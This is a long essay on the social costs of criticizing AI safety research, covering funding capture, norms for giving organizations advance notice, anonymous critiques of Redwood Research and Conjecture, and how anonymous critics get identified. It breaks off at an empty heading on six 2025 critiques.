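Soon after Transformer's article appeared, a writer on the EA Forum argued that donations like these could amount to "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains influence over the bodies meant to oversee it. The writer described how this could happen without anyone planning it. EA made AI safety a priority, which drew its members into AI companies. Some of those companies became very valuable, and their employees now want to donate part of their wealth to causes EA recommends, including the groups that evaluate the companies. These donors choose groups whose work seems useful to them, and their jobs partly shape what they consider useful.

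The writer counted an organization as captured once dependence on a funder weakened its capacity to publish something that threatened the funder's interests, even if it currently had nothing of the kind to publish and nobody had ever suppressed a finding. The writer compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that evaluates its drugs. The drugs may be good and the scientists honest, but the arrangement is still a bad one.

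This definition identifies a real risk and is also very hard to test, because an organization that publishes nothing damaging might be captured or might have found nothing damaging. The writer made three predictions for the following five years:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares will grow to a dominant share of funding for AI safety nonprofits, probably more than 40%.
- Organizations that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
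- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

The writer had no figure for current funding, but the bulletin gives a rough one of $1,852 million expected for 2026. If other donors keep giving that much, Anthropic money would have to reach about $1.2 billion a year to make up 40% of the total. The founders could provide this amount if they spent their pledges over ten years and a third of the money went to AI safety. If they spent the pledges over twenty years, about two-thirds would have to go to AI safety. The prediction could therefore come true, but it would take a large share of the founders' pledges. Gifts from other employees would reduce that share.

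Even if the first prediction came true, it would show only that the money was concentrated. The prediction about binding limits is more relevant, but those organizations might grow slowly because donors honestly think their proposals are unwise. The writer said that no single prediction would be decisive, and that two things would count against the argument: more than half of the money coming from outside the industry, and findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The tests for and against the argument can overlap. If Anthropic money made up 45% of the total and the rest came from outside the industry, the first prediction would be correct, but one of the two conditions that count against the argument would also be met.

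The writer said that growing government spending on AI safety and the arrival of established foundations from outside EA could prevent such capture, and that existing conflict-of-interest rules might already block much of the influence. Anthropic's employees may also disagree with one another, but the writer replied that donors who are similar enough could still shape which groups grow through their combined choices.

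One commenter added that people who join Anthropic probably shared many of its views before they arrived, and that this might explain their opinions more than any effect of the job. Another disagreed that no one was responsible, arguing that Anthropic was making an "active and unforced decision" to make things worse.

The argument is most convincing for groups that judge a whole company. An evaluator who concludes that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate is asking the company to delay the kind of product its employees' wealth depends on.

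## Private settlement and showing drafts first

A researcher who worries about losing a friend, a job or a grant has options other than silence and a surprise refutation. The critic of the lie-detecting probe could email its authors about the uneven answer lengths and let them decide what to do. Or the critic could write the refutation and send them the draft before posting it. The email may do the critic no social harm, but if the authors ignore it, readers will go on believing that the probe works 95% of the time. If the critic sends a draft instead, readers will learn about the flaw as long as the critic still wants to publish after hearing from the authors.

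### What researchers say in private

People in AI safety do a fair amount of their arguing in private. In an older LessWrong discussion about where people talk about global coordination on AI safety, one participant had heard from a source that some of the debate about strategy and governance wasn't public. The source said that ideas often take a while to grow into a paper or a book, and that some authors worried about spreading dangerous information. These authors also worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people know something risky, any of them can publish it, and the one who least appreciates the danger decides for everyone. The source did not mention fear of colleagues' reactions.

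The participant later saw a small sample of these documents and found them worryingly out of step with technical researchers. The documents assumed that developers could make advanced AI both safe and competitive by investing a reasonable amount in safety, so the main problem was to stop anyone from cutting corners. Meanwhile, technical researchers were discussing whether any feasible investment would be enough. If not, the world might have to agree to limit or stop AI development. Another participant had a similar impression of people working on governance. Technical researchers had little chance to correct the assumption because they couldn't read the documents.

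Someone suggested persuading researchers at the leading groups that safe, competitive AI was impossible, and asking them to tell their governance colleagues. The first participant doubted it would be so simple. One person they knew had quit a safety organization partly because they had come to think the problem was too hard, or at least that the organization's approach wouldn't work. Another had privately admitted to having little idea how their research would ever contribute to safe, competitive AI, but had apparently never written this publicly. The participant had few chances to talk privately with safety researchers, so hearing two such stories suggests there were more. Somebody else had a strongly different impression but dropped the disagreement because they thought they couldn't settle it without discussing particular people, a problem that makes claims about private conversations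 hard to dispute.

The first participant proposed a private forum where researchers could discuss such doubts more frankly, and a culture where everyone was expected to do so. The forum would reach more people than a chat over lunch, but it would leave out students, outside academics and anyone else without an invitation, some of whom might be choosing what to work on.

These stories are secondhand, and they are about confidence in a whole approach. A stronger example would be a case where researchers privately knew that a particular technical method had failed before anyone wrote it up. To document such a case, someone would have to name the method and produce a dated message or a firsthand account from before the write-up. No such case seems to be on the public record in AI safety, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because people rarely publish the emails in which they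 settle doubts.

### When an email is enough

Critics have good reason to write privately at first. The researchers who built the probe may reply within the hour that they have already tested it on answers of equal length, which would save the critic a month of work and an embarrassing post. If they haven't, they can admit it more easily without an audience. People also speak more frankly when they don't have to worry about how a sentence will look to strangers.

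But a private exchange can leave other readers with the wrong idea even when it goes well. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Arguing without warning*, imagines a critic who writes to an author, hears a good answer and drops the objection. Other readers don't see the exchange. Some of them never think of the objection and go on trusting the claim, though they would have found the answer unconvincing. Others think of the same objection and still distrust the claim, though they would have accepted the answer.

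Suppose the authors answer that the probe also scored well on another test set, and the critic accepts this and drops the question. A reader who knew that the lies in that set were also longer could have explained why the answer fails, but never hears that anyone raised the question.

Private corrections also spread slowly. If the critic tells ten colleagues and each of them tells three people who hadn't heard, 40 people know about the flaw, or about 7% of the field's estimated 600 technical staff. If the field then grows by 21% in a year, it gains at least 126 people who missed those conversations and can't search for them as they could for a forum post. A private message solves the problem only if the authors then correct the paper where readers will see it.

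### Making mistakes in public

After OpenAI published its plan for alignment research, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a post challenging Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. He passed on Yudkowsky's impression that neither company had a plan. A commenter asked why he hadn't shown the companies a draft first, which would have been more polite and might have worked better.

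Bensinger answered that he liked showing that people could discuss MIRI or DeepMind without asking first. Someone with a good question may not know whom to email, or may find emailing intimidating. He also thought it was often better for people to "screw up in public" and have commenters correct them than to work things out privately and publish a flawless version. Heavy private editing tends to hide the real reasons for a view behind more respectable ones. It also encourages people to bend their statements toward what everyone else thinks, so readers may mistake one shared opinion for several independent ones. He still considered sharing drafts useful, and expected MIRI to do it if the companies asked.

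Another commenter replied that Bensinger was a poor test of whether people could safely make mistakes in public, because the EA community takes MIRI seriously on AI safety whatever it writes. The commenter argued that giving such a group even more room for sloppy work would not encourage anyone else, and that people in more marginal positions who disagree with MIRI may become less willing to speak when its criticisms carry weight even if flawed. The commenter thought Bensinger could do more for open discussion by looking for flawed but promising work by little-known people and publicly saying what was good about it. Bensinger liked that idea, but thought established people should show their unfinished reasoning because newcomers copy them.

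The harm from a public mistake depends heavily on who makes it. Suppose a refutation has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and showing the draft to the people it criticizes lowers that to 2%. If a well-known researcher would spend two working days on apologies and corrections after a public error, the check saves a little over an hour on average (0.08 × 16 hours). If a newcomer would lose a job reference and two months of work over the same error, it saves more than three working days (0.08 × 40 days). But the newcomer also has more to fear from the people who will read the draft.

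Bensinger was criticizing companies' strategy, and his argument works better for that than for criticism of experiments. Commenters or a company's staff can quickly point out a mistaken description of the company's plans. Finding a bug in code may take days, and the commenter who challenged Bensinger doubted that forum readers would often seriously review difficult work. A critic who relies on the comments to find the bug may therefore never hear about it.

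### A public dispute among senior researchers

Well-known researchers do sometimes argue bluntly in public. In the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a published series of written debates, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers disagreed about how dangerous advanced AI would be. The last debate was between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, with comments from several others, including the funder Jaan Tallinn.

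The published log opens with part of an earlier argument between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was judging an abstract idea by the wrong standard, because people around him had taught him what a "powerful" theory should look like. Ngo replied that he couldn't tell whether the idea was defined well enough to predict anything. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, and asked Yudkowsky to assume he was "at least making a more interesting error than that." Later, Yudkowsky claimed that people who sound more optimistic than him keep their plans abstract, because the flaws become obvious once anyone fills in the details.

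The log also includes a case where checking a draft helped. Shah had summarized the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky for his newsletter, and he emailed both of them to ask whether he had misrepresented them. Both corrected him. Yudkowsky objected that Shah had called something his "main argument" when Yudkowsky had only been answering Ngo's questions. Ngo rejected a sentence implying that people would never use limited AI systems to do something that could destroy the world, because he thought plenty of people would. Shah proposed new wording, revised the summary and published it. The emails then appeared in the log, so readers could see his mistakes and the corrections.

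This was a dispute about concepts and forecasts, with no experiment to rerun. Everyone involved had an established reputation and had agreed to debate. The conversations are good evidence that senior people in the field can contradict one another harshly in public, even with a major funder present. They are much weaker evidence about the position of a junior researcher who wants to refute a senior one's experiment.

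### Giving up without being afraid

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, stopped trying to resolve old disagreements for a reason unrelated to punishment. He had spent roughly 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and about 105 with four people who worked at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. He stressed that these figures were guesses. Given that much time with the funder's staff, he was not avoiding arguments with people who controlled money.

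Soares had tried live debate, facilitated discussion and slow written exchanges, and none seemed to speed up progress. Since he and Christiano had made so little progress in all that time, he saw little point in spending an hour on someone who understood his views less well. He advised other researchers to pursue whatever they thought was fruitful and not to worry about convincing particular colleagues. For about five years he had also thought that writing up many of his beliefs wasn't worth his time because he preferred to do research, though an outsider could have mistaken his silence for caution.

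Soares's reasoning applies less to refutations of experiments. He thought that established researchers already agreed about most things that could be easily tested, and that their remaining disagreements were deep differences in how they saw the world. But people can easily test whether a probe measures the length of an answer. Soares also still recommended publishing arguments, because they can persuade bystanders even when they fail to persuade the opponent. A private conversation has no bystanders, so by his account it is less likely to change anyone's mind.

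### Advance notice on the forums

In 2023 Jeff Kaufman, a longtime member of the EA community, proposed that critics should generally let an organization review a critical post before publishing it. He argued that otherwise its staff have to drop other work, and perhaps give up a weekend, to reply quickly. If they reply late, many readers will already think less of the organization and won't see the answer. He thought a week was usually enough for the review. Critics didn't have to change the post or debate it in private, and organizations shouldn't pressure them to. He later added that critics could skip this step if they feared retaliation or had had a bad experience with the organization.

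Kaufman gave an example of each outcome. One critic sent the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator, a draft disputing its estimate of how much one person's therapy benefits the rest of their household. The institute published a detailed response at the same time as the criticism, which helped outsiders judge both. The other example was a post questioning a $1.6 million grant by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. It read to Kaufman like an exposé of corruption, and he thought Founders Pledge was right to reply in a hurry, before many people reached a wrong conclusion. Another reader saw only a dull account of somebody looking for information and not finding it.

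A later EA Forum guide by Lizka Vaintrob, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, explained how to carry out the proposal. It supplied template emails and advised critics to state a publication date, say whether they were willing to change the text, and limit the number of replies they would answer. Vaintrob considered advance notice a soft norm. She thought the strongest objection to it was that some people would feel obliged to give notice, not want to, and so never publish. She also worried that critics might soften a serious charge until readers missed it, or turn it into an insinuating question so that it wouldn't count as criticism.

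In 2025 the Forum's moderators recommended contacting people before posting criticism of their work "in almost all cases." They offered to make contact on a critic's behalf if having to do so would otherwise stop the critic from posting. They didn't expect advance notice for comments, and said they would not ban anyone or remove a post for failing to give notice. They also replaced the word "norm" with "practice" in parts of their statement to make clear that they weren't imposing a new rule.

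However, the exemptions may be hard to use. A commenter pointed out that a critic who says "I wouldn't have posted this if I'd had to contact them first" sounds lazy, so people deterred by the practice can't easily complain about it. On LessWrong, a member of the site's team added that people who fear retaliation may also be afraid to say so. To explain why they didn't email the organization first, they would have to publicly accuse it of being likely to punish them.

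The same person said that nobody needed to check with his team before criticizing its work. He wanted outsiders to be able to assume they would have heard any bad news about it. Any rule that makes criticism rarer weakens that assumption. In the earlier example with ten experts, if a duty to give notice cut the share of noticed flaws they publish from 30% to 20%, the chance that an unrefuted result is flawed would rise from about 12% to about 19%.

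Dynomight goes further and denies that critics owe anyone a warning. The blogger thinks the world has too few careful critiques and should make them easier to write. Critics might even publish without warning when the author is a friend who would gladly help, so that people don't come to see a surprise critique as aggressive. If friends always showed each other drafts, failing to do so would suggest something about the friendship as well as the work. Many friends would still find the surprise hurtful, at least until the custom caught on. Dynomight also allows that critics who are much more famous or powerful than the author should perhaps be gentler.

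### Asking the community

Jason, a public-sector lawyer, asked EA Forum users whether critics should give organizations advance notice in *Poll*, posted during the forum's *DIY Debate Week* (2025). Voters chose a point on a scale from treating notice as optional to almost always giving it. They could also use a second scale, with a midpoint of about a week, to say how much notice an organization with about seven staff should get in an ordinary case. Before the vote, Jason guessed that the median voter would be about 70% of the way toward almost always giving notice. He thought that result would be evidence of a norm with community support, though a more flexible one than the moderators wanted.

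In the comments, one voter said they had given notice a few times and felt it was right, but hadn't always been impressed by the response. They seem to have moved from 20% on the "optional" side to 80% on the other after reading the definitions *Poll* used. Another commenter wanted as little friction as possible and argued that if readers miss late replies, the Forum should change its website instead of its customs. Commenters' suggestions for the length of notice included two weeks, as plenty of time to write a few paragraphs, and three weeks, in case someone is on a two-week holiday.

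Jason wanted a reasonably clear minimum notice period that would protect critics from complaints. Without one, he expected people to argue about whether the critic had given enough notice instead of discussing the criticism. His concern is reasonable, since even a critic who waits two weeks may be faulted for not waiting three.

### Whether notice helps the critic

Advance notice of a refutation can reduce the social harm to the critic by removing mistakes and sparing the authors a shock. If notice halved the expected loss of 0.72 months from the earlier example, it would save the critic about 11 days. One email and one round of corrections should take less time than that.

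The benefit disappears if the authors ask for more. A commenter under Bensinger's post, who had interviewed many people who write for LessWrong and the EA Forum, said that the custom of showing drafts to organizations had doubled or tripled the effort of publishing and, in the commenter's experience, had already kept several important things from being said. If giving notice turned one month of work into two, the critic's loss would be nearly three times the benefit from the lower risk of resentment. Vaintrob's advice to cap the number of replies is therefore important, but a critic who depends on the authors for a reference may not feel able to enforce the cap.

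Authors who get advance notice also learn who the critic is while the refutation can still be stopped. They may ask for another month, or complain to the critic's manager or a mutual friend. Carla Zoe Cremer alleged that some early readers of "Democratising Risk" had tried to prevent its publication. A critic who gives in at this point has still annoyed the authors, and readers never see the refutation.

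Organizations can break confidentiality by accident. A commenter on Vaintrob's guide described an organization that had explicitly promised confidentiality and then forwarded the criticism to the person its author wanted to keep it from. The commenter believed this was an honest mistake by busy people. The commenter also thought organizations should make themselves available before a critic has spent dozens of hours on a polished draft. A new fact is welcome at that stage, but learning it the day before publication means starting again. A technical critic, for example, could ask for the probe's test set at the start.

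Authors sometimes don't answer critics who write to them privately. Dynomight wrote several times to ask for figures missing from the analysis in a paper on education, and got no reply. Published criticism from dynomight and two better-known writers got no response either. In such cases, giving notice takes the critic only a little time, but the delay doesn't help readers.

Some authors respond to criticism much better. One commenter on Vaintrob's guide had copied another critic's practice of letting the person criticized write replies in boxes inside the post, which gave that person the last word there. The commenter had also once criticized the economist Robin Hanson, who shared the post with his followers without mocking it. Gestures like these probably reassure the next critic more than a rule about notice would, because they show how a particular person takes criticism.

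### Whether the custom covers research results

The EA Forum's custom is mainly about organizations and people. Vaintrob thought notice was especially useful for criticism of things other than public research, such as how an organization runs, because outsiders are likely to be missing information. One critic of the moderators' recommendation mentioned having reviewed another group's report without contacting the group. Jason replied that the review did not count as criticism of a person or organization and that, as he understood it, the practice wasn't aimed at people who "merely disagree with intellectual work product like an academic article or report."

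His poll was likewise limited to criticism that could materially damage a reputation if readers saw it without a response, such as a claim of misconduct or a serious lapse of judgment. It excluded most simple disagreements, as well as replies to fairly recent posts and reports by the people criticized. Even a large majority in favor of advance notice would therefore be little evidence of whether researchers expect it before a refutation.

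The boundary is less clear in practice. Kaufman's best example of advance notice was a dispute about a research estimate. A commenter on the moderators' recommendation pointed out that a new analysis of a charity's cost-effectiveness is plainly about research, yet could make the evaluator look incompetent and cause the charity to lose its funding. Jason said he would generally prefer notice before such an analysis, especially if it relied on many assumptions or the organization was small, but often wouldn't blame a critic who gave none. He worried that organizations would publish less detail if critics could use it against them without letting them respond. A small AI safety nonprofit whose only well-known result is a probe could make the same argument.

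Support for the custom also seems weaker on LessWrong, where most technical AI safety work appears, than on the EA Forum. At one point Kaufman's proposal had a net score of 19 on LessWrong and 171 on the EA Forum. A LessWrong commenter mocked the idea as telling people to respect their betters. Researchers who post refutations on LessWrong probably face less pressure to give advance notice, though many will do it anyway out of courtesy or to catch mistakes.

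A critic who shows that the probe measures the length of answers could thus publish without warning and without breaking anyone's rule. But the former team member who knows that the team reported only the best of three test sets would be suggesting misconduct or at least bad judgment, and so would be expected by custom to email the team first, despite having the most damaging evidence.

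## Anonymous criticism

The former team member who knows that the builders of the lie-detecting probe reported only the best of three test sets may be afraid to email them before publishing a criticism. The critic could instead publish anonymously, which makes retaliation less likely, but then the critic gets no credit and readers have less information for judging whether to trust the criticism.

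In the earlier example, a critic who signs a refutation loses an expected 0.72 months to resentment. If people identify one anonymous critic in ten, the expected loss from publishing anonymously is about 0.07 months. Anonymity then saves about 20 days, so a critic who expects to gain more than that in esteem or job offers from a good refutation does better to sign it. A critic who cares only about their own career has no reason to publish anonymously, since the work takes time and brings them nothing. People who do it anyway presumably care about the field or have some interest that readers can't see, such as a rival project.

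The most thorough anonymous criticism in AI safety came from an account called Omega, which published critiques of Redwood Research and the alignment company Conjecture in 2023. Both critiques assess the organization and judge the quality of its research at length, but neither refutes an experiment.

### Who Omega was and how it worked

Omega's introduction to the series described its primary authors as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical person who knew the EA community. An early version of the Redwood post, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, listed two technical researchers, one senior and one junior, and others who had spent significant time in the Bay Area. Both can be true, since some contributors to a post may not be primary authors of the series. But readers couldn't tell how many people agreed with a given judgment.

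The anonymous critics wrote that they would have liked to sign their posts but believed it would be "professionally unwise." They didn't say who might punish them. They also warned readers not to assume they had nothing to gain from the posts, personally or professionally.

Omega chose organizations that received more than $10 million a year and had faced little outside evaluation, reasoning that such groups influence the whole field and have ample resources to reply. Redwood and Conjecture were both close to the threshold. Redwood had received about $21 million over roughly two years, a third of it for running a shared office, and Conjecture had raised roughly $10 million in 2022. Omega left out OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because others had already criticized them.

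Omega wanted newcomers to hear the criticism that experienced people shared in private. The posts drew on published research, news articles and interviews, but also on conversations with employees and the authors' own observations. When a claim came from the authors, they often couldn't say so without risking identification, so a reader who saw that "people" had complained couldn't know whether the authors were among them.

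Omega sent both organizations drafts before publishing. Omega estimated that the Redwood post took at least 50 hours and regretted not also showing the final version to a few reviewers outside Redwood.

### Redwood Research

The Redwood post appeared in March 2023, when the nonprofit was about two years old. Omega thought Redwood had done some useful research, but too little for the money, most of which came from Open Philanthropy. They partly blamed a shortage of senior machine learning researchers. Their main example was a project to train a language model so thoroughly against difficult inputs that, as far as anyone could tell, it would never describe someone getting hurt. Redwood had already reported that the project fell well short of this goal. Omega wasn't surprised, because hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade on similar defenses with little success.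 They thought a more thorough literature review could have saved considerable time and money.

Omega also complained that Redwood left much of its research unpublished, and that conferences had accepted only two of its papers. One of these impressed them, but no more than projects by two independent researchers and by two PhD students. They suggested that Open Philanthropy might have funded Redwood too generously because of its board and personal ties to Redwood. They also alleged that managers had contributed to burnout and had sometimes dismissed people with little warning.

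Redwood had sent corrections to the draft. It privately disagreed with the claim that its leaders gave work culture a low priority. It also considered the paper Omega had singled out less significant than another of its projects, a method for testing explanations of what a neural network computes. After publication, Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, objected that the $20 million figure for its research wrongly included the shared office. Omega agreed and recommended using $14 million.

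Another of Omega's comparisons seems to have the same flaw. They wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but not 3.5 times the output. The center received about $3 million a year, so the ratio of 3.5 matches Redwood's total of about $10.6 million a year, which includes the office. For the $7 million a year that went to Redwood's own work, the ratio is about 2.3. Readers can check this calculation from the numbers in the post without knowing who wrote it.

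Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, argued that Omega's method would make any ambitious research program look bad, since a failed project always seems predictable afterwards. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but had spent several months on approaches it should have dropped within one or two. He also rated Redwood's technical chief, Buck Shlegeris, much more highly as a researcher than the post had. Some contributors changed their minds about Shlegeris, and Omega revised the passage on the failed project. Because Steinhardt signed his comment, readers could see that he knew the work but wasn't a neutral judge of it.

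Another commenter pointed out that Redwood was not the best-funded nonprofit lab Open Philanthropy had supported, because OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it received $30 million in 2017. The post now makes an exception for that grant. Omega also withdrew a complaint about behavior at the shared office after checking with its contributor and learning that the incident had happened elsewhere. Only the contributor could have caught that mistake, unlike the mistakes in public facts that readers had caught. Omega's non-technical author later admitted to not scrutinizing some contributions carefully enough.

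### Conjecture

The June 2023 post on Conjecture, a London company, was harsher. Omega judged most of Conjecture's public research to be low quality and doubted that all of it together would meet the standard of a workshop paper, which needs less novelty than a full conference paper. They complained that Conjecture's posts mixed speculation with evidence and didn't say how confident the writers were. They advised people to choose most other AI safety organizations over Conjecture as an employer, and advised funders to give it nothing more until it had dealt with their concerns.

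Omega also questioned the trustworthiness of Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy. Some of the evidence was public. As a student in 2019, Leahy had announced that he had reproduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2, and later explained that mistakes in his testing had made his much weaker copy look better than it was. The more serious allegations depended on people Omega wouldn't name. They said Conjecture had given investors a more product-focused account of its plans than it gave people in EA, and had exaggerated its standing in AI safety when dealing with governments.

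Conjecture's leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They said they couldn't respond properly to private conversations whose details Omega had obscured, and that they had already publicly acknowledged that their research output was weak. They offered to debate, but Omega said they didn't have time, and anonymous critics could hardly have accepted a live debate anyway. Omega made the tone more neutral and stated more clearly that Leahy had admitted his mistake, but kept the main criticisms.

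Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the recommendations were far too confident given how little inside knowledge the critics had. He said that Conjecture had labeled its early findings as preliminary, and that judging exploratory research by its first results would push everyone toward small, safe projects. Rohin Shah answered that funders have to judge an organization by something, and that a public recommendation against an employer shouldn't need stronger evidence than a recommendation in favor. Hobbhahn, who had thought the advice against working at Conjecture was unjustified, now thought it needed different wording instead. Omega then revised the advice to say which people might still do well there.

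Hobbhahn and Omega never settled what Conjecture had told investors. Current and former staff told Hobbhahn that Leahy was direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risks of AI. Omega replied that their sources had talked to investors, or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations, but that the company might have been more open with some investors than with others. Neither side could name its sources. Unlike Omega, Hobbhahn was not anonymous, so readers could take his judgment and connections into account.

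### What readers could check

The two posts contain claims of very different kinds:

| Omega's claim | Evidence | Could a reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood's model still described injuries after training | Redwood's own write-up | Yes |
| Conferences had accepted two Redwood papers | Conference records | Yes |
| Redwood's unpublished research was generally worse than its published research | Reviewers who had seen it | No |
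| Redwood dismissed some staff with little warning | Conversations with staff and others | No |
| Leahy overstated his copy of GPT-2 in 2019 | His own public correction | Yes |
| Conjecture's posts failed to separate evidence from speculation | The posts | Yes, though readers may disagree |
| Conjecture described itself differently to investors and to EA | Unnamed sources | No |

Some of Omega's conclusions depended more on unnamed sources than others. A reader who ignored those sources would still have reason to think that Redwood's project had failed and that Conjecture's published evidence was thin, but would have much less reason to distrust Conjecture's dealings with investors and governments.

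Omega encouraged people to make up their own minds instead of deferring, "especially to an anonymous group of individuals!" This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the evidence is a conversation that only the authors and their sources know about.

### Objections to unnamed critics

One commenter observed that any trust the authors had earned under their own names could not help readers judge the disputed claims. Suppose a reader initially gives an allegation a 30% chance of being true. A critic with a good record would make the allegation 80% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false, so hearing it from that critic raises the chance to about 77%. An unknown critic who might be a rival would make it 80% of the time if it were true but 40% if it were false. Hearing it from this critic raises the chance only to about 46%, even if the unknown critic is the same careful person.

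Readers also couldn't see the authors' interests, which became important once people started asking Omega for advice. Someone at Manifund, a funding platform that was deciding how to handle a grant request from Apollo Research, asked on Omega's page what Omega thought of Apollo. There is no sign that Omega abused this influence, but outsiders wouldn't have known if the authors were competing with Apollo for money or still annoyed at Hobbhahn.

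Others accused Omega of looking only for faults. Omega replied that organizations already advertise their strengths, while critics get little reward for pointing out weaknesses. A reader answered that Omega should give good and bad points the weight they deserve and not try to correct for other people's publicity. The reader had a point, because someone who sees only the critique can't tell whether the organization lacks a strength or Omega left it out. Another commenter feared that the posts would do unwarranted damage to organizations doing important work. Redwood's main funder, at least, still supported it in 2026.

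Anonymous authors can also avoid answering for their mistakes by abandoning the account and starting another. Omega instead spent hours answering comments and logging corrections. The non-technical author took the criticism of the Conjecture post hard and suspected that people would have phrased it more gently if the authors had used their names. They had also found it easier to look for the truth without a reputation to protect, but were sad that nobody would recognize the work. So anonymity may protect a critic's career without making the reaction any less unpleasant.

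Anonymity also made it hard for Omega to find another technical contributor. Few people want unpaid work that may attract hostility and can't go on a CV, and Omega had to trust any recruit with its members' identities. Omega planned a post on Anthropic, and a reader later expressed regret that the series hadn't continued.

Another reader, apparently Oliver Habryka (Omega's answer thanked "Oli" for an offer of help), strongly disagreed with both critiques and thought "a bunch of things are off" about them, but wanted more people to examine organizations in this way. He had substantial concerns of his own about Conjecture and had been considering a post about them. He thought the discussion of Leahy's character was the most important part of Omega's post, especially after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor. Much of that discussion relied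 on unnamed sources, which made it one of the hardest parts for readers to check.

### A panel to vet the authors

An EA Forum post attacking "anonymous hit pieces" called on Omega to disclose all of its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. The post acknowledged that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing and very sensitive subjects, but argued that it also lets people make damaging accusations without anyone knowing what they stand to gain. As a compromise, it suggested letting a small panel of highly trustworthy people from different organizations and backgrounds learn the critics' identities and review their credentials, funding and possible biases.

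The post came from a throwaway account. Its author denied being a friend or close associate of anyone who ran or worked at the organizations concerned, but readers couldn't verify that either. One commenter thought that if people needed to hide their names even to criticize Omega, they must strongly fear the consequences, and that this supported Omega's choice. The author saw no inconsistency and offered to go through verification if someone set it up.

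A panel would protect critics better than full public disclosure, which might identify them at once. It could also confirm that an author was a technical researcher with four years' experience and didn't work for a competitor. But it couldn't confirm what Conjecture told investors unless the sources agreed to talk to it too. In a field where people share friends and funders, critics might also struggle to find panelists they trusted. A single trusted person would be safer than a panel, because if each of five panelists had a 2% chance of letting a name slip, the chance of a leak would be about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵), as high as the chance of identification assumed at the start of this section.

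Journalists already do some vetting of anonymous critics. When a former OpenAI employee anonymously described the company's publication review to Transformer, the reporter could find out whether the person had worked there. Readers still had to trust the reporter, but the reporter had signed the article and could lose their reputation over it.

### Other critics without names

A pseudonymous essay in 2022 argued that EA had a conflict of interest because it relied on money from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed that November. Readers didn't need to know who wrote the essay to assess its argument. They could confirm from public sources that Bankman-Fried was funding much of EA's work, and see why this might discourage people from questioning him.

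In January 2023 a group in EA published "Doing EA Better" under a shared name. "Doing EA Better" argued, among many other things, that EA welcomes shallow criticism more readily than deep criticism. A group can hide its members well, because even someone who correctly guesses one of them can't tell which sentences that person wrote. Cremer and Kemp had signed similar criticism, so readers who doubted something in their paper at least knew whom to ask.

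Later in 2023, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, 1a3orn, published something closer to a technical refutation. A policy paper had argued against openly releasing the most powerful AI models, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. 1a3orn reviewed the paper's biology citations and concluded that none was good evidence that they could, and that much of the case went back to one experiment without a control group. Readers could check the citations themselves. They could also look up 1a3orn's other writing, because a pseudonym used for years builds up a record that a new account like Omega's lacks.

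Anonymous refutations of particular alignment experiments are much harder to find, and no prominent one from 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. This could mean that critics don't need anonymity for such work, that they don't trust it to protect them, or that few people write refutations of any kind.

### Evidence that doesn't need a name

An anonymous critic of the lie-detecting probe could publish the equal-length test set and the code to run it. If the probe also fails when other people run the code, the critic's motives matter very little.

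In the earlier illustration, an unknown critic's allegation had about a 46% chance of being true. Suppose rerunning the code would rule out nine in ten false claims and no true ones. A claim that survived the check would then have about a 90% chance of being true, more than the 77% for an uncheckable claim from a trusted critic.

Readers still have to trust the critic to some extent. The critic may have tried many test sets and published the one on which the probe did worst, just as the probe's builders published the one on which it did best. But other people can respond by writing their own test sets, whereas nobody can rerun a conversation with an investor. The method also fails if the critic needs a company's private model or data, because readers can't repeat the test and the critic is easier to identify when few people could have run it.

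### How easily people can guess

In a small field, a few personal details can come close to identifying an anonymous critic. AI safety had an estimated 300 technical staff in 2022. If the field had been growing by 21% a year, only about 140 of them could have had four years' experience (300 ÷ 1.21⁴). Suppose half of the 140 had worked in the Bay Area, and a fifth of that group had heard a particular piece of gossip. A critic who revealed all three facts would be one of about 14 people. Most of the other 13 would be suspected of writing something they hadn't, and might not learn of the suspicion until an application failed.

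Conjecture reasoned similarly. Its leaders believed that most of the post drew on discussions in August 2022 among the company, about 15 regrantors and the staff of the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the exchange. They concluded that someone had leaked the discussions to the authors or that one of the authors had taken part. Omega replied that more than 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions, but removed a reference to one conversation and some figures on the company's growth plans. Conjecture may have been wrong about the source, but it had already narrowed its suspicions to a few dozen people at most.

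A website that keeps critics' names secret can also expose them by accident, and the exposure can't be undone. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the website that many machine learning conferences use for peer review, let people look up the names of anonymous reviewers.

The former member of the probe team has the worst of these problems. Perhaps five people know about the two abandoned test sets, so mentioning them would almost reveal who wrote the post. The critic could instead publish a new test set with answers of equal length and leave out the history. Any outsider might have thought of that test. Readers would learn that the probe doesn't work, but not that the team had seen worse scores and didn't report them.

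## Does social cost explain the missing refutations?

If friendships, jobs and grants deter people from publishing refutations, those that do appear should come disproportionately from people with no tie to the target, from the target itself and from anonymous writers. Six critiques from 2025 allow a rough check. Five are about technical safety research, and one is about a forecast of AI progress.

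### Six critiques from 2025

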